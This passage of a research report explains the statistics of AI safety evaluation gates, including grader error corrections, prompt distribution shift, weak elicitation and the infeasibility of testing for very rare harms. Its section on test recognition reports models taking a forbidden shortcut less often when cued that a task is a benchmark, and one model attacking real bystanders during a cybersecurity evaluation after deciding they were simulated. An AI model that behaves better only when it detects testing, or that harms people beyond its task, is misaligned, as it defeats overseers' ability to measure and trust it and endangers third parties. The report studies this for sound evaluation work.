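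*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a small model that trains on problems it proposes itself. To show improvement, a new version must pass an exact paired sign test at the 5% level. This test ignores problems on which both versions do equally well and counts how often the new one wins among the rest. If the versions were equally good, the new one would have a 50% chance of winning each of these and a 3.1% chance of winning five out of five. A group of related problems counts as one. The gate also rejects a version whose accuracy falls by more than 0.05 on any earlier test suite. If testers apply this limit directly to observed accuracy, they are using the first rule in the table, which let through about 41% of updates just beyond the margin.

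For agents, Bhardwaj defines a regression as a fall in pass rate of more than a set margin, and estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But 100 runs is too few for an agent that starts at a 90% pass rate. By the standard formula for two separate samples, with a 5% error rate and 90% power, detecting a fall to 80% takes about 214 runs of each version.

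Small declines also add up over successive releases. Ten updates that each stay within a margin of one percentage point could raise the harm rate from 1% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with the same fixed reference model or setting a limit on the total decline. Error rates also accumulate, so a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any bad release in a series has to divide that 5% among the releases in advance.

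## Which errors remain however many samples are taken?

A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which prompts and replies a test includes. It holds only if the grader labels replies correctly, the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, the testers draw out what the model can do, and the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. If any of these assumptions is false, the test estimates the wrong rate, and more trials make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

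### How grader errors change the measured rate

A grader can miss harmful replies and can flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If a model's true harm rate is p, the share of all replies that the grader would flag over endless trials is

a = p · s + (1 − p) · f

This is the apparent rate, and it is what the test actually estimates. For a true rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it comes to

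0.005 · 0.9 + 0.995 · 0.01 = 0.45% + 0.995% ≈ 1.4%

Only 0.5% of the model's replies are harmful, half the 1% limit, but the model will usually fail the test. Harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 199 to one, so false alarms make up about 69% of the flags even though the grader's false-alarm rate is small. A larger test makes it more likely that the model wrongly fails. On the test that allows five failures in 1,049 trials, this model would pass 57% of the time with a perfect grader but passes only 0.2% of the time with the imperfect one.

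Even a model that never produced a harmful reply would have an apparent rate of 1% with this grader and would pass only about 5% of the time. A gate with a 1% limit therefore needs a grader with a false-alarm rate far below 1%, or people who check every flagged reply. Checking flagged replies removes false alarms but does not find the harmful replies that the grader missed.

Harmful replies that the grader misses cause false passes. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies and raises no false alarms, the apparent rate is half the true rate. A test with 299 clean trials then bounds the apparent rate at 1% and the true rate at 2%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1%, the limit, would pass this test 22% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Testers would need 598 clean trials to bring that down to 5%.

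*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The change from overstating to understating occurs at a true rate of f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the false alarm rate and s is the sensitivity. For the grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, this is about 9%, so the grader overstates every harm rate that a strict gate would accept.

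### Correcting the rate with human labels

If testers know s and f, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.5%, the correct answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a grader that does better than guessing, meaning s is larger than f. The result can be negative if the grader flags a smaller share of replies than f. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%.

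Testers do not know s and f, so they estimate them from a calibration set, a group of replies that both people and the grader have labelled. The estimates bring in sampling errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is

[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

for n replies labelled only by the grader, m₀ that people judged harmless and m₁ that people judged harmful. Testers can make the first term tiny by running the grader on more replies, but only more human labels reduce the other two.

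In simulations with 1,000 graded replies and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues' corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates. But the corrected intervals can be far too wide for a safety gate. In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Prediction-powered inference instead takes the grader's rate on the large set and adds the human rate minus the grader's rate, both measured on the calibration set. Suppose the grader flags 1.445% of a very large set. On 1,000 calibration replies, it flags 15 and people judge five harmful. The estimate is 1.445% − 1.5% + 0.5%, or 0.445%.

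A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's labels a weight λ:

p = h + λ(g − c)

Here h is the human rate on the calibration set, g is the grader's rate on the large set, and c is the grader's rate on the calibration set. With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human rate. Testers choose λ to minimise the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight.

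For rare harms, these methods save human work only if false alarms are very rare. The table applies the variance formulas to a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% and a grader with 90% sensitivity. It assumes unlimited grader labels and a calibration set drawn at random from the model's replies.

| Method | Human labels needed, 1% false alarms | Human labels needed, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
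| People only | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,610 | 360 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2,080 | 300 |
| PPI++ | 720 | 260 |

Every entry gives the same precision. With 1% false alarms, a developer using the Rogan–Gladen correction would need more than twice as many human labels as one with no grader. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. On the chatbot votes, none of the seven model graders they examined gave lower variance than using the human labels directly, although one did on an easier benchmark.

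The table relies on normal approximations, which are inaccurate when 1,000 labels contain only about five harmful replies. For a gate with a clean result, testers can use exact bounds instead. False alarms can only raise the apparent rate, so the true rate is never more than a / s. Testers can compute an upper bound on a and a lower bound on s, each with a 2.5% error rate, and divide the first by the second. If the grader flags all 50 of 50 known harmful replies, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 93%, and a 1% limit requires 396 clean trials. If it flags 45 of the 50, the lower bound is 78%, and the same limit requires 470 clean trials.

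All of these corrections assume that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the calibration set as on the test set. Lee and colleagues explain that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if harmful replies are more common in one set than in the other, as long as s and f stay the same. That difference biases prediction-powered inference, so its calibration set has to be a fair sample of the replies under test.

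Developers may want to save money by reusing the calibration set from an old model. Suppose the grader's false-alarm rate was 1% on that set but is 0.6% on the new model's replies. If the new model's true harm rate is 1.2%, the grader flags about 1.7% of its replies, and the corrected estimate is 0.76%. The model exceeds a 1% limit, but the corrected estimate is well below it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data on a benchmark of exam questions. Fiedler measured grader quality by J, which is s − f in the notation above, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Using one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate that ranked the worse model higher. The error from a mismatch grows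 in proportion to 1/J. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, though this requires some of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

### How well model graders have done in tests

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight graders on the same 1,040 replies from two small Llama models under attack. One annotator had labelled 48 of them harmful. The table shows four of the graders. Its last two columns use the formula for the apparent rate and assume that each grader would have the same error rates on another model.

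| Grader | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Apparent rate at a true rate of 0.5% | Apparent rate at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 992 (2.7%) | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 (94%) | 20 of 992 (2.0%) | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 (56%) | 6 of 992 (0.6%) | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 (27%) | 45 of 992 (4.5%) | 4.6% | 5.0% |

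With a 1% limit, three of the four graders would fail a model whose true rate of harmful replies is 0.5%. OpenAI Moderation gives almost the same apparent rate for a good model as for one with four times as high a true rate. The HarmBench classifier does best here only because it rarely raises false alarms, and it misses almost half of the harmful replies.

Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. Of the HarmBench classifier's 16 misses on one model, 14 involved requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, but it also made plain mistakes, flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. One person assigned the labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one reference point rather than the truth.

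The measured rate also depends on the cut-off for counting a reply as harmful. One grader scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. With a 3% limit, the model would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The choice of grader also changed which model looked safer. The annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI Moderation at 3.5% and 7.7%.

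*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance on harder cases. It checks several safety graders against 6,642 human labels of replies that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the graders averaged under 60% accuracy. Combining graders did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong label.

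Those figures cover only replies that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful before people labelled them. This selection left out the many obvious refusals that graders get right, so the figures do not describe graders' accuracy in ordinary tests. It also means the study cannot show how many harmful replies automatic graders miss overall. The study shows that graders are unreliable on the replies that decide the result of a strict gate. It also found that attacks which try many times can appear successful because false alarms accumulate. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a grader would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time.

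In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies, chosen partly because automatic graders disagreed about them. After resolving their own disagreements, they still considered 108 ambiguous. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. A gate has to specify how to count partial compliance, because more careful labelling may not settle such cases.

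Published error rates need checking too, since some use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a grader with human labels on 270 replies and reports a 9.6% false negative rate and a 3.7% false positive rate. It gets these rates by dividing 26 false negatives and 10 false positives by all 270 replies. The paper's other figures imply that people judged about 195 replies harmful and 75 harmless, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful replies and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. A tester who put 3.7% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would badly underestimate the false positive rate.

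### When test prompts differ from real use

Even a perfect grader measures harm only on the prompts in the test. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to every prompt of one type and to no others, and this type makes up 0.1% of the pool testers draw from but 10% of the prompts users send. The model then passes the 299-trial test 74% of the time, although 10% of its replies to users are harmful.

Kaur makes the general point that if testers draw prompts from a distribution Q and users draw them from a distribution P, a clean result bounds the harm rate under Q but not under P. Harmful prompts could be arbitrarily rare under Q and still make up almost all prompts under P. To apply a result under Q to P, testers need an assumption that links the two distributions.

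If no type of prompt is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test. With w = 5, a 1% limit in use requires a bound of 0.2% in the test, which takes 1,497 clean trials. This error multiplies with grader error. With w = 5 and a grader that misses half of all harmful replies, 299 clean trials show only that the harm rate in use is at most 10%. If the test leaves out a type of prompt that occurs in use, w is infinite and no number of trials is enough.

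Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Two methods of representing text as numbers gave similar results. Prompts from the same benchmark had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 to 0.19, while benchmark prompts and user queries had an average similarity of about 0.06. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the user queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

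Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the conversations sample ordinary use and a harmful-prompt benchmark is meant to resemble attacks. The benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Similarity of wording also does not measure w, because prompts that look different may be equally likely to draw a harmful reply.

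A model may also have learned to refuse particular phrasings from public benchmarks without having learned to avoid the harm itself. Kaur therefore asks developers to report how results change when a request changes form but keeps its meaning, and how much worse the model does against kinds of attack they held back from training.

### Weak elicitation and positive controls

In a capability test, the measured success rate depends on the tools, instructions and time that testers give the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, succeeded on 5% of the tasks in one test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw. When a different team gave it better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it succeeded on 71% of the tasks in a single attempt and on all of them with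 several attempts.

Running the original test a thousand times would have confirmed the 5% figure precisely. If the developer's limit had been 10%, the model would have passed with high confidence, even though anyone with the better scaffolding could have got it to score 71%.

To assess the risk of misuse by people, testers need to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as attackers could. Developers can give their testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. The same paper warns that these advantages disappear if someone steals the model, and that further training works only where people can supply examples of success. Such examples may not exist for abilities beyond those of human experts.

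A positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability, helps testers detect weak elicitation. Testers run it through the same procedure as the new model. If it also fails, the tasks or tools are at fault, and a low score from the new model is no evidence of safety.

The control also shows how much weight a failure deserves. Let q₁ be the procedure's success rate on models that have the dangerous capability and q₀ its success rate on models that are acceptably safe. In Kaur's formula, n independent failures multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

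[ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]^n

A single trial may be a whole red-team campaign. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed trial divides the odds by nine. If q₁ is 90% but q₀ is 85%, five failed trials together divide the odds by only 7.6, because the procedure succeeds on almost any model.

The control's measured success rate also has sampling error. If the control succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the observed q₁ is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is 72%. At that lower bound, with q₀ still at 10%, one failure divides the odds by only 3.2. Testers must also assume that the new model would respond to the procedure as the control does, which may be false if the two were trained differently. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the success rates on them.

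### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects signs of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how often this happens. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews test transcripts, and another model scores how strongly awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a developer cannot correct the measured harm rate.

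*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. With a 10% limit, Fable 5.2 would pass with the line and fail without it. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

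Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of models that state in their reasoning that they are being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that this stated awareness had little effect on behaviour in benchmarks, Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5, and Schoen and colleagues found that it reduced covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its tasks, but cautions that they may be aware without mentioning it. A count of such statements is therefore a lower bound on awareness.

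If models behave better when they recognise a test, the gate leans towards false passes. Suppose that a model recognises 95% of trials as tests and gives harmful replies in 0.1% of those. In the other 5% of trials, and always with real users, it gives harmful replies 3% of the time. Its measured rate is

0.95 · 0.1% + 0.05 · 3% ≈ 0.25%

In use, the model's failure rate is three times the 1% limit. It passes the 628-trial test, which allows two failures, about 80% of the time, and the 1,049-trial test, which allows five, about 95% of the time. The model is more likely to pass the larger test because that test measures its 0.25% failure rate in testing more precisely. The counts would not reveal the problem, since a model with a true rate of 0.25% everywhere would produce the same results.

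The bias can also go the other way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Its belief that it was in a test was associated with worse behaviour. They recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of alignment failures (cases where a model does not act as its developers intend), even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

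Testers can compare runs with and without a cue that signals a test, as peralice did. A difference shows that the model is sensitive to the cue. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For a gate, that is an inconclusive result, and more trials of the same kind cannot resolve it.

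## Can testing rule out rare but catastrophic behaviour?

If a test finds no misbehaviour, it shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three divided by the number of independent trials. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million replies would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a model that gives 100 million replies a day would misbehave about 100 times a day. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates from far fewer samples, but these methods rely on assumptions that are hardest to check for the rarest behaviour.

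A model that misbehaves once in a million replies passes the 299-trial test 99.97% of the time. Three million short replies may be affordable, but three million agent runs would cost $15 million to $45 million at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 each. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag about 3,000 harmless replies in three million, and people would have to check them all.

### How far a clean result can shift the odds

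Kaur treats a safety test as a choice between two hypotheses: the model has an elevated harm rate p_u, or it has a lower, acceptable rate p_s. The formula for failed red-team trials applies here too: n independent clean trials multiply the odds of the elevated rate by the likelihood ratio

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio near 1 means the result provides almost no evidence. In most of Kaur's examples the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench then divides the odds of the elevated rate by about 14 if that rate is 1%, but only by 1.3 if it is 0.1%, and barely changes them if it is 0.01%.

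Kaur also works backwards from the largest test a developer could run to the lowest harm rate it can address:

p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / [N · (1 − r)]

N is the largest feasible number of trials, r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, and τ is the factor by which a clean result must multiply the odds. Kaur derives τ from the relative severity of the two errors. With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and a requirement only to halve the odds (τ = 0.5), the lowest elevated rate that meets the requirement is about one in 72,000. If the elevated rate were one in a million, 100,000 clean trials would lower the odds by only 5%.

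Even if the acceptable model never misbehaved (r = 0), the lowest rate the test could address would only fall by half, to about one in 144,000. Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 trials, and a developer who can run ten times as many can test for rates ten times lower.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

With one failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

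The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into changes in the odds that the model has the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |
| 0.001% | divided by 1.003 | multiplied by 1.995 |

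At 1%, even one failure counts in the model's favour, because a model with that rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight, in opposite directions, at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is 0.13%. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure above that value, and weaker below it. Kaur uses this result to argue that a clean run of modest size is informative for fairly common harms, against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

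For rare harms, the comparison understates the evidence from a single failure. It considers only two possible failure rates, so when r = 0.5, one failure can at most double the odds in favour of the higher rate. But suppose the two rates are one in a million and one in two million. A failure in 520 prompts would be extremely unlikely at either rate, so a tester who saw one should conclude that both are probably wrong. The exact 95% lower bound on the failure rate after one failure in 520 prompts is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the higher rate.

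Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a certain output at all. A reproduced finding with a 5% chance of being a false positive multiplies by 20 the odds that the model can. A clean result hardly changes those odds, however many trials were run, because a model that produces the output very rarely would also give a clean result. For a catastrophic behaviour, asking whether the model can produce it at all may be the more useful way to interpret a single failure.

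### What eight test suites can support

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published evaluation suites. The table shows four of them. The power column gives the chance of detecting a difference between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% harm rate.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
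|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

None of the eight reaches 80% power for this comparison, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Bounding one model's rate takes fewer prompts, and seven of the eight have the 299 required for a 1% limit. At a harm rate of 0.1%, none is large enough to keep the false-pass rate below 5%.

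The audit concerns only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the eight suites do not measure harmful replies. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur included them because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of claim.

Kaur then lists how many clean trials each claim requires, again setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate. The last column extends the same formulas to a rate of one in a million.

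| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the elevated rate are halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 | 1.4 million |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 | 3.0 million |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 | 4.6 million |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 | 9.2 million |

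A test of any size can put an upper bound on the rate of a harmful behaviour, but the bound may be far above the rate that matters. A developer who is worried about a harm with a rate of one in 10,000, and who sees no harmful outputs on AdvBench, can claim only that the rate is probably below one in 174. Kaur recommends publishing that bound instead of reporting that testers observed no harmful outputs.

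All these figures assume independent trials, so a set of related prompts has to be larger. The figures also depend on what the grader counts as a failure. Counting borderline replies raises the measured rate, which can make it feasible to test for a rare harm. A developer could, for instance, count every reply that gives partial help with a weapon, but would then need evidence of how often partial help leads to the catastrophic outcome.

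More trials add even less if a model recognises the test and settles on one way of behaving throughout. Kaur argues that all the results then depend on that single choice, so together they reveal no more about the model than the choice does. According to Kaur, the limit would be overturned if someone found an adaptive method for which the amount of testing needed grows more slowly than one divided by the harm rate.

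### Why a red-team campaign counts as one trial

A red-team expert can study each reply and adjust the next message, which makes a rare failure easier to elicit but also makes the messages dependent on one another. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. If five campaigns of 100 messages each all fail to elicit the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 45%. A tester who counted the messages as 500 independent trials would instead report an upper bound of 0.6% per message.

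Five campaigns can still be strong evidence if they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, Kaur calculates that one failure is as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean replies to a fixed set of prompts, assuming an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence either way.

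Testers can use a positive control to measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because testers need models they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on this second rate, which is cautious because it understates how strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model is acceptable.

Campaigns help most with misuse and hidden capabilities, where skilled effort can bring out the behaviour. They help much less with a failure that occurs at random once in a million ordinary replies. A few hundred messages would almost never trigger it, so the campaign would nearly always find nothing, whether the model was safe or unsafe.

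*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testers who estimate a system's danger by the most dangerous ability that any test detects, which gives only a lower bound. If tests detect abilities at a constant rate k along a scale of danger, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than d is e^(−kd). Testers can reduce this shortfall only by making the tests near the system's true level of danger more sensitive, so adding tests for mild dangers does not help.

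### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about safety-critical software decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that only just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, which is over 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

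Butler and Finelli also ask whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

Their argument has an exception for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly in tests. A program that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Testers of language models are partly in this position, because they can run many copies in parallel. The cost of running and grading millions of trials is a bigger obstacle for them than the calendar time.

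*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less valuable to remove. In the paper's data from a command and control system, after 40 failures total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule this out only by running the program for a long time without failure. A developer who retrains a language model after each bad reply faces the same difficulty.

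Redundancy does not avoid the limit. If two safeguards each independently miss one attack in 1,000, together they miss one in a million. But if a tenth of the attacks that get past one safeguard also get past the other, together they miss one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot establish independence between separately written programs at such low failure rates, because this would again take too much testing.

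Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough for the most demanding requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also warns that merely following a standard may lead them to miss chances to reduce risk.

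### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

With language models, unlike aircraft software, testers can get a failure probability for each input even when no failure occurs. A model assigns a probability to every token, so testers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a specific harmful reply to find how likely that reply is without ever sampling it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict the riskiest prompt in a large deployment. For each prompt with probability p of drawing the behaviour, they compute the score

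ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

They fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. On this line, the exponent of the riskiest prompt's probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the riskiest in 10,000, and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

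The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the riskiest prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 10^(−4.5), about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some were off by far more. The method was better at predicting how often a prompt would exceed a set probability, with an average error of a factor of about 6 (0.8 orders).

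Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted the replies that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce such a reply more than 50% of the time.

The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time. This is the most important figure for a gate, because a developer who compared such a forecast directly with the limit could pass many models whose risk is slightly above it. The method gives a single estimate with no confidence bound, so the developer would have to add a safety margin based on past errors. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a deployment of 100 million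 is a factor of 100,000. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers have every reason to make this false.

### Why estimates of a tail's shape are fragile

The straight line is correct only if the tail of the scores falls off exponentially, as Jones and colleagues assume. Statisticians describe the tail's shape with a number called the tail index, ξ, which is 0 for an exponential tail. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit.

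Small differences in ξ can greatly change a long extrapolation. In the example above, the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100 million is about 30% if ξ is zero from the 1,000-prompt level onward, about 6% if ξ is −0.1, and about 82% if ξ is 0.1.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examined how reliably testers can measure this number. Zhou had four open models complete prompts from a public toxicity test and scored each completion from 0 to 1 with a program called Detoxify. Zhou then fitted a tail to the scores above a high cut-off, usually the top 5%.

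In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a model with the same model with noise added to its input. The tail index appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fitted curve matched the data in a standard check. But the top 5% contained only 100 scores. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

Zhou gives a formula for the number of scores above the cut-off that each model needs:

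n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

This gives 80% power to detect a difference of Δξ at the 5% level. With ξ near zero and a cut-off at the top 5%, the minimum is about 7,860 prompts per model to detect a difference of 0.2, 31,400 for 0.1 and 125,600 for 0.05. Zhou's own rule needs more prompts because it also requires that the confidence intervals do not overlap. With enough prompts to detect a difference of 0.1 by the formula, Zhou's rule reaches 80% power only for a difference of about 0.15.

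More data did not remove every error. Even with 30,000 prompts, the tails at first looked very heavy, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2, because Detoxify's scores cannot exceed 1 and the most toxic completions piled up just below it. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale with no upper limit, the indices at the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0. One pair of models still seemed to differ at the top 3% cut-off but not at the other four, so a researcher who reported only the 3% result would have published a false finding.

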